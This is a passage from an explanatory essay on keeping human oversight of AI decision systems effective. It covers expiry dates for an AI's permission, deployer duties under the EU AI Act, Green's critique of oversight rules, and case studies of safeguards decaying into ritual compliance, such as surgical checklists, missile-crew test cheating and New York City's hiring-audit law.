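The most important remedy is to keep a fallback, but the office doesn't need enough staff to stop using the AI for all claims at once. Doing that would take about 3,333 extra hours a month, or 20 more full-time staff. If the office divided its claims into ten types of about 1,000 each and gave each type its own expiry date, it would need only two spare people to be able to refuse to re-authorize the AI for any one type. Until they were needed for that, those two could do the blind re-reviews. Continuity drills would show whether they could take over the AI's work.

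Separate dates also make a lapse less drastic. The office could go further and decide in advance that when the AI's permission expires, it will stop recommending decisions but keep summarizing flood files. An approver is more likely to refuse renewal if refusing means a slower month rather than a shutdown.

Exit terms in the contract keep *C* down. OMB advises agencies to consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor and to retain rights to their data. A claims office would want its files and the record of its corrections in a form that another system can read, and the right to continue month by month at the current price while it leaves the vendor. The decision on the AI's permission must also come before the contract's notice deadline. If the contract renews in January for three years unless the insurer gives 90 days' notice, the insurer must decide before October. If it decides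 in February, it will have to pay for three years whether or not it uses the system.

Some events should bring the expiry date forward, most clearly a model update. Cuts to the review team, a new type of claim or an alarm from a blind sample could also trigger an early decision. If the vendor updates the model every month, a full re-authorization each time would be impractical. The office could instead run its 200 reference claims through the old and new versions and have someone read every case in which the answer changed. If the number of answers that got worse exceeded the limit management had agreed, the permission would end within 30 days unless the approver renewed it. The contract would need to require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available for the comparison.

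The system's owner should not be the person who renews its permission. M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer, but OMB encourages agencies to let officials accountable for the system's results accept the risk. Those officials may need the system to meet their targets. In the claims office, the chief risk officer could decide on renewal, with instructions to count losses to claimants as well as costs to the insurer.

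Finally, the expiry date has to take effect in the software. The AI's access to flood files could depend on a credential that stops working on that date, with warnings 90 and 30 days before. The chief risk officer would need the power to extend the credential, since a major storm could arrive in the last week. One 30-day extension, for one type of claim and with written reasons, would cover such an emergency without allowing a blanket extension like OPM's.

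## What the EU AI Act asks of organizations that use AI

An organization can drop tests, reporting rules and expiry dates that it set for itself. The European Union's AI Act gives deployers some duties that they can't waive, and gives others to the provider, the organization that puts a system on the market under its own name.

Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI that helps decide who receives public benefits, who gets credit, and what people pay for life or health insurance. The claims office in the earlier examples settles storm and flood claims, so its system would probably not count as high-risk. A welfare office or a bank that scores loan applicants would have nearly all the duties below.

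### What binds deployers now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026. It amended the AI Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What begins to apply to deployers |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and the AI-literacy duty in Article 4 |
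| August 2, 2026 | Duties to disclose some uses of AI |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Articles 26 and 27, for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Article 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The disclosure duties cover deep fakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric data, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. These duties require organizations to tell the public that AI is involved, but do nothing to keep human review careful.

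The literacy duty applies to every deployer, whatever the risk, but the Omnibus weakened it. Deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers thought the stricter version unsuitable for some organizations and burdensome for small ones. The duty could counter drift that begins when staff don't know what a system gets wrong. However, a deployer can show compliance with course materials and attendance records, which would not reveal a fall in the share of errors its reviewers catch.

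Deployers have had little official help with the high-risk duties. On May 19, 2026, the European Commission released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described guidance on deployers' obligations as future work. The Omnibus has since required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 too, but it set no deadline for them.

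Some deployers may never come under the high-risk rules. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of a model if one copy was sold before that date. A private bank could apparently buy an old model in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties as long as the design stayed the same. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same. Drift in human review, such as reviewers no longer reading carefully, would not end the exemption because it does not change the system's design.

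### Article 26, duty by duty

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text of Article 26. The table lists seven of the article's duties. As they are worded, a deployer could probably meet all seven even if its reviewers' catch rate fell by half.

| Duty | Drift it could check | Evidence of compliance | Why the catch rate could still halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Use for unsuitable tasks | Written procedures | Staff can follow each step and read less carefully |
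| Assign oversight to competent people with authority and support | Reviewers who lack training or power | Names, job descriptions, training records | Qualified people also lose attention |
| Keep input data relevant and representative | Incomplete or outdated files | Data checks | Good data doesn't make anyone read the output |
| Monitor the system | A model that gets worse | Monitoring reports | The reports need not cover the reviewers |
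| Suspend a system that may present a risk, and tell the provider and authority | Continued use after a warning | Notices and suspension records | The deployer must first have reason to suspect a risk |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Loss of records | The logs | Nobody has to analyse them |
| Inform affected workers before using a system at work | Introducing AI without staff knowing | A dated notice | The notice comes before any drift |

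The duty to follow a provider's instructions could achieve more if providers used it. For example, if the instructions required a welfare office to plant errors every quarter, the office would have to take appropriate measures to do so. However, demanding instructions make a product harder to sell.

Article 25 is a stronger check on gradual changes in what a deployer uses a system for. Suppose a bank buys a general-purpose AI system to summarize letters, and its staff begin asking the system which applicants are creditworthy. The bank can then become the system's provider, with much heavier duties, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. But the bank has to notice the change, which may not be apparent from any single question a loan officer asks.

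The oversight duty comes closest to protecting the catch rate. Overseers must have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A regulator could argue that reviewers who get four minutes for a check that takes ten lack that support. The deployer could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organize its own resources. Even if the regulator won, reviewers with enough time could still stop looking for errors.

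The monitoring duty may discourage an office from testing its reviewers. A deployer must suspend a system when it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A welfare office may have such a reason if tests show that its reviewers miss most wrongful refusals, and is less likely to have one if it never tests them. A bank or other financial institution that follows EU rules on internal governance automatically satisfies the general duty to monitor.

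Logs could show how quickly reviewers accept the AI's recommendations, if the system records this. However, an office that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum can't compare reviewers' habits at the end of the first year with their habits at launch. How long logs should be kept depends on the system's purpose, and data-protection law may limit it. An office could keep a summary of the first months, without personal details, as a baseline.

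Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can request an explanation of the AI's role. The office does not have to disclose how long an official spent on the file, although that information could expose drift. It can truthfully answer that a trained official reviewed the recommendation, even if the review took ten seconds.

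### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

A provider could cite an on-screen warning and a page in the manual as evidence of compliance. Vicente and Matute's experiment suggests that a warning helps somewhat, but awareness alone doesn't ensure careful checking. A reviewer can define automation bias in a quiz and then approve the next 50 recommendations unread, so the share of errors that reviewers catch could halve even if they remain aware of the bias.

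Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a provider can warn reviewers about the bias, but the deployer may set a quota that leads them to ignore the warning. They also doubt that a duty of awareness is easy to enforce. They propose that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

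### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how using certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use them. It covers public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

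In its assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, how often and over what period. It identifies who could be harmed and how, describes the human oversight, and explains what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The EU's AI Office must supply a template for the assessment. The deployer may reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case or one by the provider. This saves work, but the earlier assessment may miss local conditions such as a shortage of reviewers.

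The assessment could check drift by recording how the organization meant to use the system. If an office wrote that two officials would read every refusal and now only one does, anyone who compares the document with the work can see the change. But a statement such as "a trained official reviews each recommendation" would remain true even if officials came to catch only half the share of errors they once did.

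Under Article 27, the deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any of the required information has changed. The article sets no date for a review, so updates depend on the deployer noticing its own drift.

### Incidents and fines

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. This duty could stop an organization from treating serious harm as routine, and the notices are evidence of compliance. The duty doesn't cover a wrong recommendation that a reviewer corrects. Some wrongful refusals may also fall below the threshold, so they could become much more common in an office without it having to report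 any of them.

Regulators can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000.

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows that Articles 4 and 27 are not on the list of breaches that carry this fine. Member states must still set penalties for breaches of the Act in general, so breaking those two articles may have consequences under national law. Each member state also decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so in some countries a welfare office may face no fine, although its claimants usually can't apply elsewhere.

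When regulators set a fine, they consider whether the deployer was negligent, what measures it had in place and whether it reported the breach itself. A deployer that tests its reviewers could use the results to show that it took oversight seriously, which partly offsets the incentive not to look for problems.

### What the articles leave out

Articles 4, 14, 26 and 27 do not demand four of the practices discussed so far:

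- **Tests of reviewers.** Article 26 covers the qualifications of overseers and the operation of the system. It does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.
- **Practice without the AI.** Overseers need the necessary competence, but they don't have to show that they could still decide cases unaided. The organization doesn't have to rehearse an outage.
- **An expiry date.** The impact assessment states the intended period of use, but permission does not end when that period does.
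- **A protected near-miss scheme.** Deployers must report serious incidents to outsiders. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but this would not necessarily help a reviewer who admits an honest mistake to her employer.

The Act has a stricter rule for one use of AI, identifying a suspect from recorded images. Police generally need authorization for this from a judge or another authority whose decision is binding, and they must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must also submit annual reports. A welfare office, by contrast, can use its system indefinitely without asking again.

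The Act also doesn't prevent a deployer from adopting any of the four practices voluntarily.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His survey of 41 such policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), found that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore offer a safeguard that doesn't work, which helps governments justify flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have to reject or fix.

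Green also thinks that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions offer superficial protection, because an agency may be able to satisfy them by having an official click "approve". If the decision is wrong, that official may take the blame for a system that the agency chose and a vendor built.

Suppose staff working alone decide 4% of benefit applications wrongly. An AI system is faster but gets 10% wrong, so the minister would refuse to let it decide alone. The agency promises that reviewers will catch 80% of the system's errors, which would leave 2% of decisions wrong, and the minister approves the system. If the reviewers actually catch 40%, then 6% of decisions are wrong and claimants are worse off than when staff decided alone.

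If staff alone are wrong on a share *m* of cases and the AI on a larger share *a*, the AI with review makes fewer errors only if the catch rate exceeds

1 − *m*/*a*.

The threshold for the catch rate here is 60%, assuming reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation. The minister should therefore ask for evidence that the rate will stay above it.

Many of the experiments already discussed support Green's first claim, although catch rates vary widely with the task. His second claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done with the same system without being able to promise human oversight.

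The Act does not rely on oversight alone, since providers must also manage risks, use suitable data and meet requirements for accuracy. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight under Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Defenders of the Act therefore have a good answer to the charge that it excuses bad systems, but that answer is little evidence that overseers will reduce the remaining risks.

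Weak review can also be better than none. If the agency would have used the AI anyway, reviewers who catch 40% of its errors still protect many claimants, and abolishing the duty to review would hurt those claimants. Green's objection is strongest when an agency would not adopt the system without the promise of review.

The most promising reply is to test the oversight itself, which Green also favours. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also propose several layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs while others look for patterns across many decisions. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving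 people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

Technical standards could make this a practical requirement. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, points to a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the final standard called for tests of human performance, providers might include such tests in their instructions, which deployers would have to follow. A single test before launch would answer part of Green's objection, but detecting drift would require repeated tests.

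### A welfare office's first year

Suppose a welfare office starts using an AI system for housing-benefit applications in January 2028. The system is new to the market, so the exception for older systems doesn't apply. The office handles 1,000 applications a month. At the error rates in the minister's example, the AI gets 100 of them wrong, whereas staff alone would get 40 wrong.

| Quarter | What the office does to comply | Catch rate, which nobody measures | Wrong decisions a month |
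|---|---|---|---|
| First | Has completed its impact assessment, checked that the system is in the EU database, and trained its reviewers | 80% | 20 |
| Second | Monitors the AI's accuracy as instructed and finds no change | 70% | 30 |
| Third | Keeps its logs and answers requests for explanations | 50% | 50 |
| Fourth | Trains replacements for two reviewers and confirms that the assessment is up to date | 40% | 60 |

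By December, the office has made 480 wrong decisions, as many as staff alone would have made and twice as many as it would have made if the catch rate had stayed at its launch level. It also has a training record for every reviewer, monthly monitoring reports and a complete impact assessment. An inspector who checked only these documents might find nothing wrong.

The office could have made the assessment more useful by including a promise to test its reviewers with 100 planted errors each quarter and to return to manual decisions if they caught fewer than 60%. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so one test could only just distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60%. If a July test had revealed the fall and staff had decided applications without the AI from August, the office would have made 80 fewer wrong decisions by the end of the year.

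However, the office could respond to a bad result by changing the 60% in its assessment to 40%. Article 27 requires up-to-date information but sets no minimum catch rate. The market surveillance authority would still have the original assessment, but someone there would have to compare it with the new one and object.

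## How safeguards decay into ritual

Ritual compliance means continuing to carry out a safeguard after it has stopped affecting decisions. The welfare office in the previous example completed all its paperwork while its reviewers' catch rate fell by half. Blind samples, planted errors and expiry dates can decay in the same way while their records still look complete.

Suppose the claims office requires a senior employee to sign every refusal of a claim over $10,000, about 300 refusals a month. At first, she reads each file and sends back about six refusals a month. The table shows three ways such a rule can fail.

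| What happens | Type of failure | What the records show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters go out without her signature | Open violation | Missing signatures | Enforce the rule |
| She only ever received a one-page summary, which could not reveal a mistake | Useless from the start | Every letter signed, none ever sent back | Redesign the rule or abolish it |
| She used to read the files but now signs them in batches | Ritual compliance | Every letter signed, and the number sent back falls from six a month to none | Restore the reading or abolish the rule |

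An auditor who counts signatures will notice only open violations, such as a missing signature. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, distinguishes between a stated control, an operating control, and evidence that the control operated. Here the stated control is the rule requiring signatures, and the operating control is the signer's reading of the file, which requires time, information and the authority to refuse. A signature is evidence that she signed, but not that she read the file.

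### Why empty safeguards survive

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt the rules and departments that outsiders such as regulators and customers expect, because they need those outsiders' approval. Following the rules closely would often disrupt the work, so organizations keep the formal structure separate from what staff do each day, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid inspecting the work too closely. For example, an insurer might promise its customers human review and then set a quota that leaves no time for it. This can happen without anyone lying, because managers can assume in good faith that the reviewers are doing their job.

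Audits can help turn a safeguard into a ritual. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check whether the organization has a system for controlling it. The organization then learns to produce whatever auditors can check. Power drew largely on British institutions and did not measure how often this happens, but his argument fits an auditor who confirms that reviews were signed but can't judge the reviews themselves.

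Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) distinguish safety work (the meetings, forms and audits done in the name of safety) from the safety of work, which is whether the job hurts anyone. Safety work can reassure a board or win a contract without making the job less dangerous, and organizations will keep doing it as long as it brings those benefits. The Department of Veterans Affairs was measuring safety work when it reported that managers were visiting hospital wards more often.

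With Rob Alexander, Rae had earlier described "probative blindness" (2017), in which a safety activity gives people more confidence than its results can justify. The extreme case is a test that could not have revealed bad news. Probability makes the point precisely, because a result should change someone's belief only according to

new odds = old odds × P(pass if careful) / P(pass if careless).

Suppose a manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the reviewers are careful. The reviewers take an online quiz about automation bias, which careful reviewers pass 95% of the time and careless ones 90%. A pass should raise the manager's estimate only to 81%. If careless reviewers passed just 20% of the time, as they might on a test of whether they catch planted errors, a pass would raise the estimate to 95%, though it would look the same on a compliance report.

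### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counting the sponges. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) measured results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) did the same for 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had begun requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist.

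| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. This rules out a drop near the halving seen in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller one that would still save many lives.

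In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape explained the result by saying that many teams had probably treated the checklist as a ritual rather than really using it. The hospitals themselves reported nearly perfect compliance, but such reports can be badly wrong. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision checks every time. On average, the teams had carried out 4 of the 13 checks.

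The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff knew researchers were collecting data. Deaths fell most in the poorer hospitals, and the fall in the richer ones, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals resembled the richer group and had less room to improve. Urbach and colleagues also compared periods of only three months, which may be too short for a team to change how it talks.

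Later evidence suggests that the checklist can help if hospitals introduce it with care. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in random order across surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In South Carolina, the death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in 14 hospitals that completed a checklist programme, while it rose slightly in the state's other hospitals. But those 14 hospitals had chosen to take part and may have been improving anyway.

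Leape's explanation is plausible, but the Ontario researchers did not watch operations, so their figures can't confirm it. If he is right, the checklist lost its effect when it spread from enthusiastic hospitals to reluctant ones, rather than decaying over time within one hospital. An insurer faces the same risk when it makes all its branches copy a review procedure that worked in one.

### Perfect scores at a missile base

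In January 2014 the US Air Force revealed that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. At one point the Air Force implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers.

The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers believed they needed 100%. Most did not need to cheat to pass, since about 95% passed when the Air Force retested its missile crews that month.

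The tests were meant to show commanders what their crews did not know. An officer who honestly scored 92% revealed a gap that an instructor could have fixed, but he also hurt his chances of promotion. In an extreme case of Goodhart's law, nearly everyone came to score 100%, and commanders could no longer tell from the scores which crews knew the procedures and which had received the answers by text message.

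The Air Force afterwards made the monthly tests pass or fail, which removed the reward for a perfect score. The claims office could create the same bad incentive by tying bonuses to the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers would soon warn each other about suspicious files, as office workers do about phishing tests.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has run one of the few large experiments with a compulsory check on organizations that use AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who rely substantially on automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results, and notify candidates.

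The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city sets no minimum, and under its guidance employers need not act on audit results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

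For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for disclosures required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human conclusion. Each employer judges this for itself, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or does not need one.

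Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but auditors told the same research group in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer risks a city fine of up to $1,500 a day for hiding a bad audit, but publishing it may give a plaintiff evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

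The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and reported in December 2025 that the enforcement was ineffective. When his auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department's own reviews of companies' published audits were, in effect, a formality. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32. The department had a workbook for such investigations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither.

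These 32 companies were also the easiest to check, because researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found that they had published audits. Companies that published nothing received even less scrutiny.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and closer review of the audits. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. Wright and colleagues had concluded that the law gave the department no power to look for violations unprompted, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department did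 have that power.

The audit requirement remains in place, and Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) still listed the city's protections among current laws in November. A state law signed in December 2025 expressly allows discrimination claims based on a tool's effects, without proof of intent. This makes the consequences of a bad impact ratio more serious, but it also gives employers another reason not to publish one.

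The city has similar trouble tracking its own AI. In 2026 the Comptroller criticized the city for relying on agencies to report which tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That number doesn't show which tools are missing or whether anyone checks the listed ones, though a longer list may well be better.

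Local Law 144 resembles a safeguard that was weak from the start, because it requires a test but leaves open who must take it and what counts as failing. It does not exactly fit the definition of ritual compliance, since nobody has shown that the audits ever changed hiring decisions. The city's review of the 32 audits is a better example of ritual.

### Amazon and the banks on human approval

*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, published by Amazon Web Services in April 2026, warns that requiring human approval for every action by an AI agent may overwhelm reviewers. Approval then becomes a ritual, "reflexive rather than deliberate", and the reviewers take the blame for failures they were in no position to prevent. The document recommends keeping human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions, and restricting everything else with fixed software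 limits that the agent cannot change.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job, then an okay job and soon a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He linked this decline to the normalization of deviance, the subject of a talk he gave in 2017.

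Neither source gives figures, although the decline fits Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) points out that customers can run far more AI agents on Amazon's services if nobody has to approve each action.

Amazon's retail business had recently moved the other way by requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. It was responding to four serious website incidents in one week in March (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had caused it by following advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

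The two policies are compatible if the senior engineers review only changes that could do serious damage. But a review that starts after an accident is especially likely to decay, because the alarm fades as the outages stop. To know later whether the engineers are still reading the changes, Amazon would need to record how many they alter in the first months.

AWS also proposes that organizations record what an agent recommended, what the human decided and what happened, then relax approval requirements once the record shows sustained agreement. This works badly if the reviewers have stopped paying attention. In the claims office, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors agree with the AI on 98.4% of drafts. If they approve everything unread, they agree on 100%, and the AI appears ready for more autonomy. Recording what happened would correct this mistake where failures are obvious, as when a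 website crashes, but would help little with wrongly refused claims, most of which nobody discovers.

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey in which the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals what human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. The most common answer, from 34%, was reviewers' tendency to defer to the system, followed by badly aligned incentives at 27%. These are opinions about risk, and the article does not report a failure at a named bank.

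Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that proper checking may cost more than the AI saves. In his example, an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank in that position has a strong reason to keep requiring a sign-off but stop verifying the documents.

### Three tests for a living safeguard

An organization can ask three questions of any safeguard.

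**When did it last change a decision?** A long silence can mean that a safeguard is dead or that there was nothing to find. If a working safeguard would change an average of *λ* decisions over some period, and these occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about

e^(−*λ*).

The probability that a working safeguard never acts in a given period falls to 5% when *λ*, the number of times it is expected to act, is 3. The signer in the claims office is expected to send back six refusals a month, so a month without any has a probability of about 0.2%, and the office should investigate. A safeguard expected to act once in ten years could go 30 years without acting before that suggested a problem, so the office has to test it with a drill.

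Some safeguards also work by deterrence. Reviewers may draft refusals more carefully because they know a senior signer will read them, which leaves the signer less to send back. A safeguard can also change many decisions for the worse, so the office should check some of the changes.

Before the result of an exercise arrives, someone should write down what would count as failure. If every possible result leads to the same next step, the exercise can't inform anyone.

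**Who would notice if the safeguard stopped?** The best answer is a named person who is waiting for its output but doesn't run it. The table applies the three tests to the practices described so far.

| Practice | Decision it should change | Result that counts as failure | Who would notice if it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review | Number of files per reviewer | Five escaped errors in a sample of 500 | Whoever receives the quarterly figure |
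| Planted errors | Training, quotas or the reviewers' role | A catch rate below the limit set beforehand | Reviewers, who would no longer get feedback |
| Manual-operation exercise | Staffing and the fallback procedure | Unaided errors well above the baseline, or late urgent claims | The team, which may be glad of the free morning |
| Independent challenge | Where the organization uses the AI | Challengers miss a flaw that someone planted in a model | The board, if it expects their report |
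| Dissent channel | Use of the AI on disputed claims | A reply that is late or avoids the question | An objector, but only when there is one |
| Near-miss reporting | Procedures and software | A falling share of known near misses reported | Staff who read the monthly list of changes |
| Sunset clause | Whether the AI keeps its permission | Renewal despite evidence below the agreed limit | Possibly nobody, if someone makes the permission permanent |
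| EU impact assessment | Oversight arrangements | None, unless the deployer sets one | The regulator, if it compares versions |

The last column contains the weakest answers. For example, routine renewal can leave a sunset clause in place for years without anyone considering whether to refuse. Test calls like the Comptroller's may help with the practices nobody would miss. An insurer can send a test objection through its dissent channel and see who answers and when. It can also set a trial permission to expire on a Friday and check on Monday whether the software cut off access.

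### Keeping safeguards alive

Leigh Coney, a consultant cited in an American Banker article, recommends rotating AI reviews among teams, appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week and occasionally bringing in outside experts. Reviewers would also state how confident they were, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. Rotation makes sense because a newcomer is more likely to compare the work with the written rule than with local habit. However, it sacrifices some expertise, and it will not help if every team has the same impossible quota. Coney's suggestions are reasonable, but the article reports no trial of them.

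Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) compared deaths among Medicare patients at US hospitals during weeks of unannounced accreditation inspections with deaths in the weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. The difference was small, about 0.12 percentage points after adjustment, but it suggests that staff worked differently while inspectors were present and then went back to normal. A visible surprise inspection may therefore show an organization at its best, a problem that a blind sample of finished work avoids.

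The strongest evidence on outside checks comes from a randomized trial by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to commission pollution audits and chose and paid the auditors themselves, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the trial can't show which mattered most.

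Like the old system in Gujarat, New York's hiring law has employers hire their own auditors, though the auditors can't have a financial stake in the employer or the result. A city or a trade association could assign the auditors instead and repeat some of their calculations.

The remaining option is to remove a safeguard that no longer works. Rae, Provan and colleagues use the term "safety clutter" for procedures that accumulate without making work safer. Such procedures survive partly because a manager who removes one will get the blame if something goes wrong, but nobody is blamed for keeping it. But a useless safeguard takes time from useful ones, and auditors may be taking smaller samples because they rely on it.

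The office should test a safeguard before removing it. Suppose the office plants errors in 50 large refusals and the signer catches none. By the rule of three, she probably catches less than 6% of such errors, so claimants would lose little if she stopped. At three minutes a file, her 300 signatures take 15 hours a month, enough time for 45 blind re-reviews. The office might instead give her time to read the files properly, since she used to send back six wrongful refusals a month. Removal is harder to justify for a safeguard against rare disasters, because a lack of past incidents and a small test are both weak evidence that the safeguard is unnecessary.

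### Who checks the checkers?

All these remedies face the same objection. If reviewers drift, the judges who check them may drift too, and so may the risk officer who checks the judges, so each new check will need a check of its own.

Extra checks can take little time because each can work on a small sample. If judges decide 500 of the 10,000 claims again and someone else checks 25 of those 500, the additional check takes about eight hours. The main difficulty is that a new check may fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each of two checks has a 20% chance of becoming a ritual within a year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is only 4%. If one budget cut would ruin both, that chance could be as high as 20%, and a third check under the same budget would not lower it.

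An organization can therefore do more by having different checks test each other than by adding more checks. The claims office uses reference claims to test the judges and the judges to test the reviewers, and successful appeals can expose errors that all of these checks missed. The Gujarat trial shows that auditing the auditors can work, even though nobody audited the people who repeated the measurements.

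The chain of checks can also end with the people harmed by the mistakes, who already have a reason to care. But they have to know that a mistake occurred and be able to reach someone who will act. A job applicant in New York may never learn that a hiring tool rejected her, and when the Comptroller's auditors called to complain, three out of four calls were misrouted.
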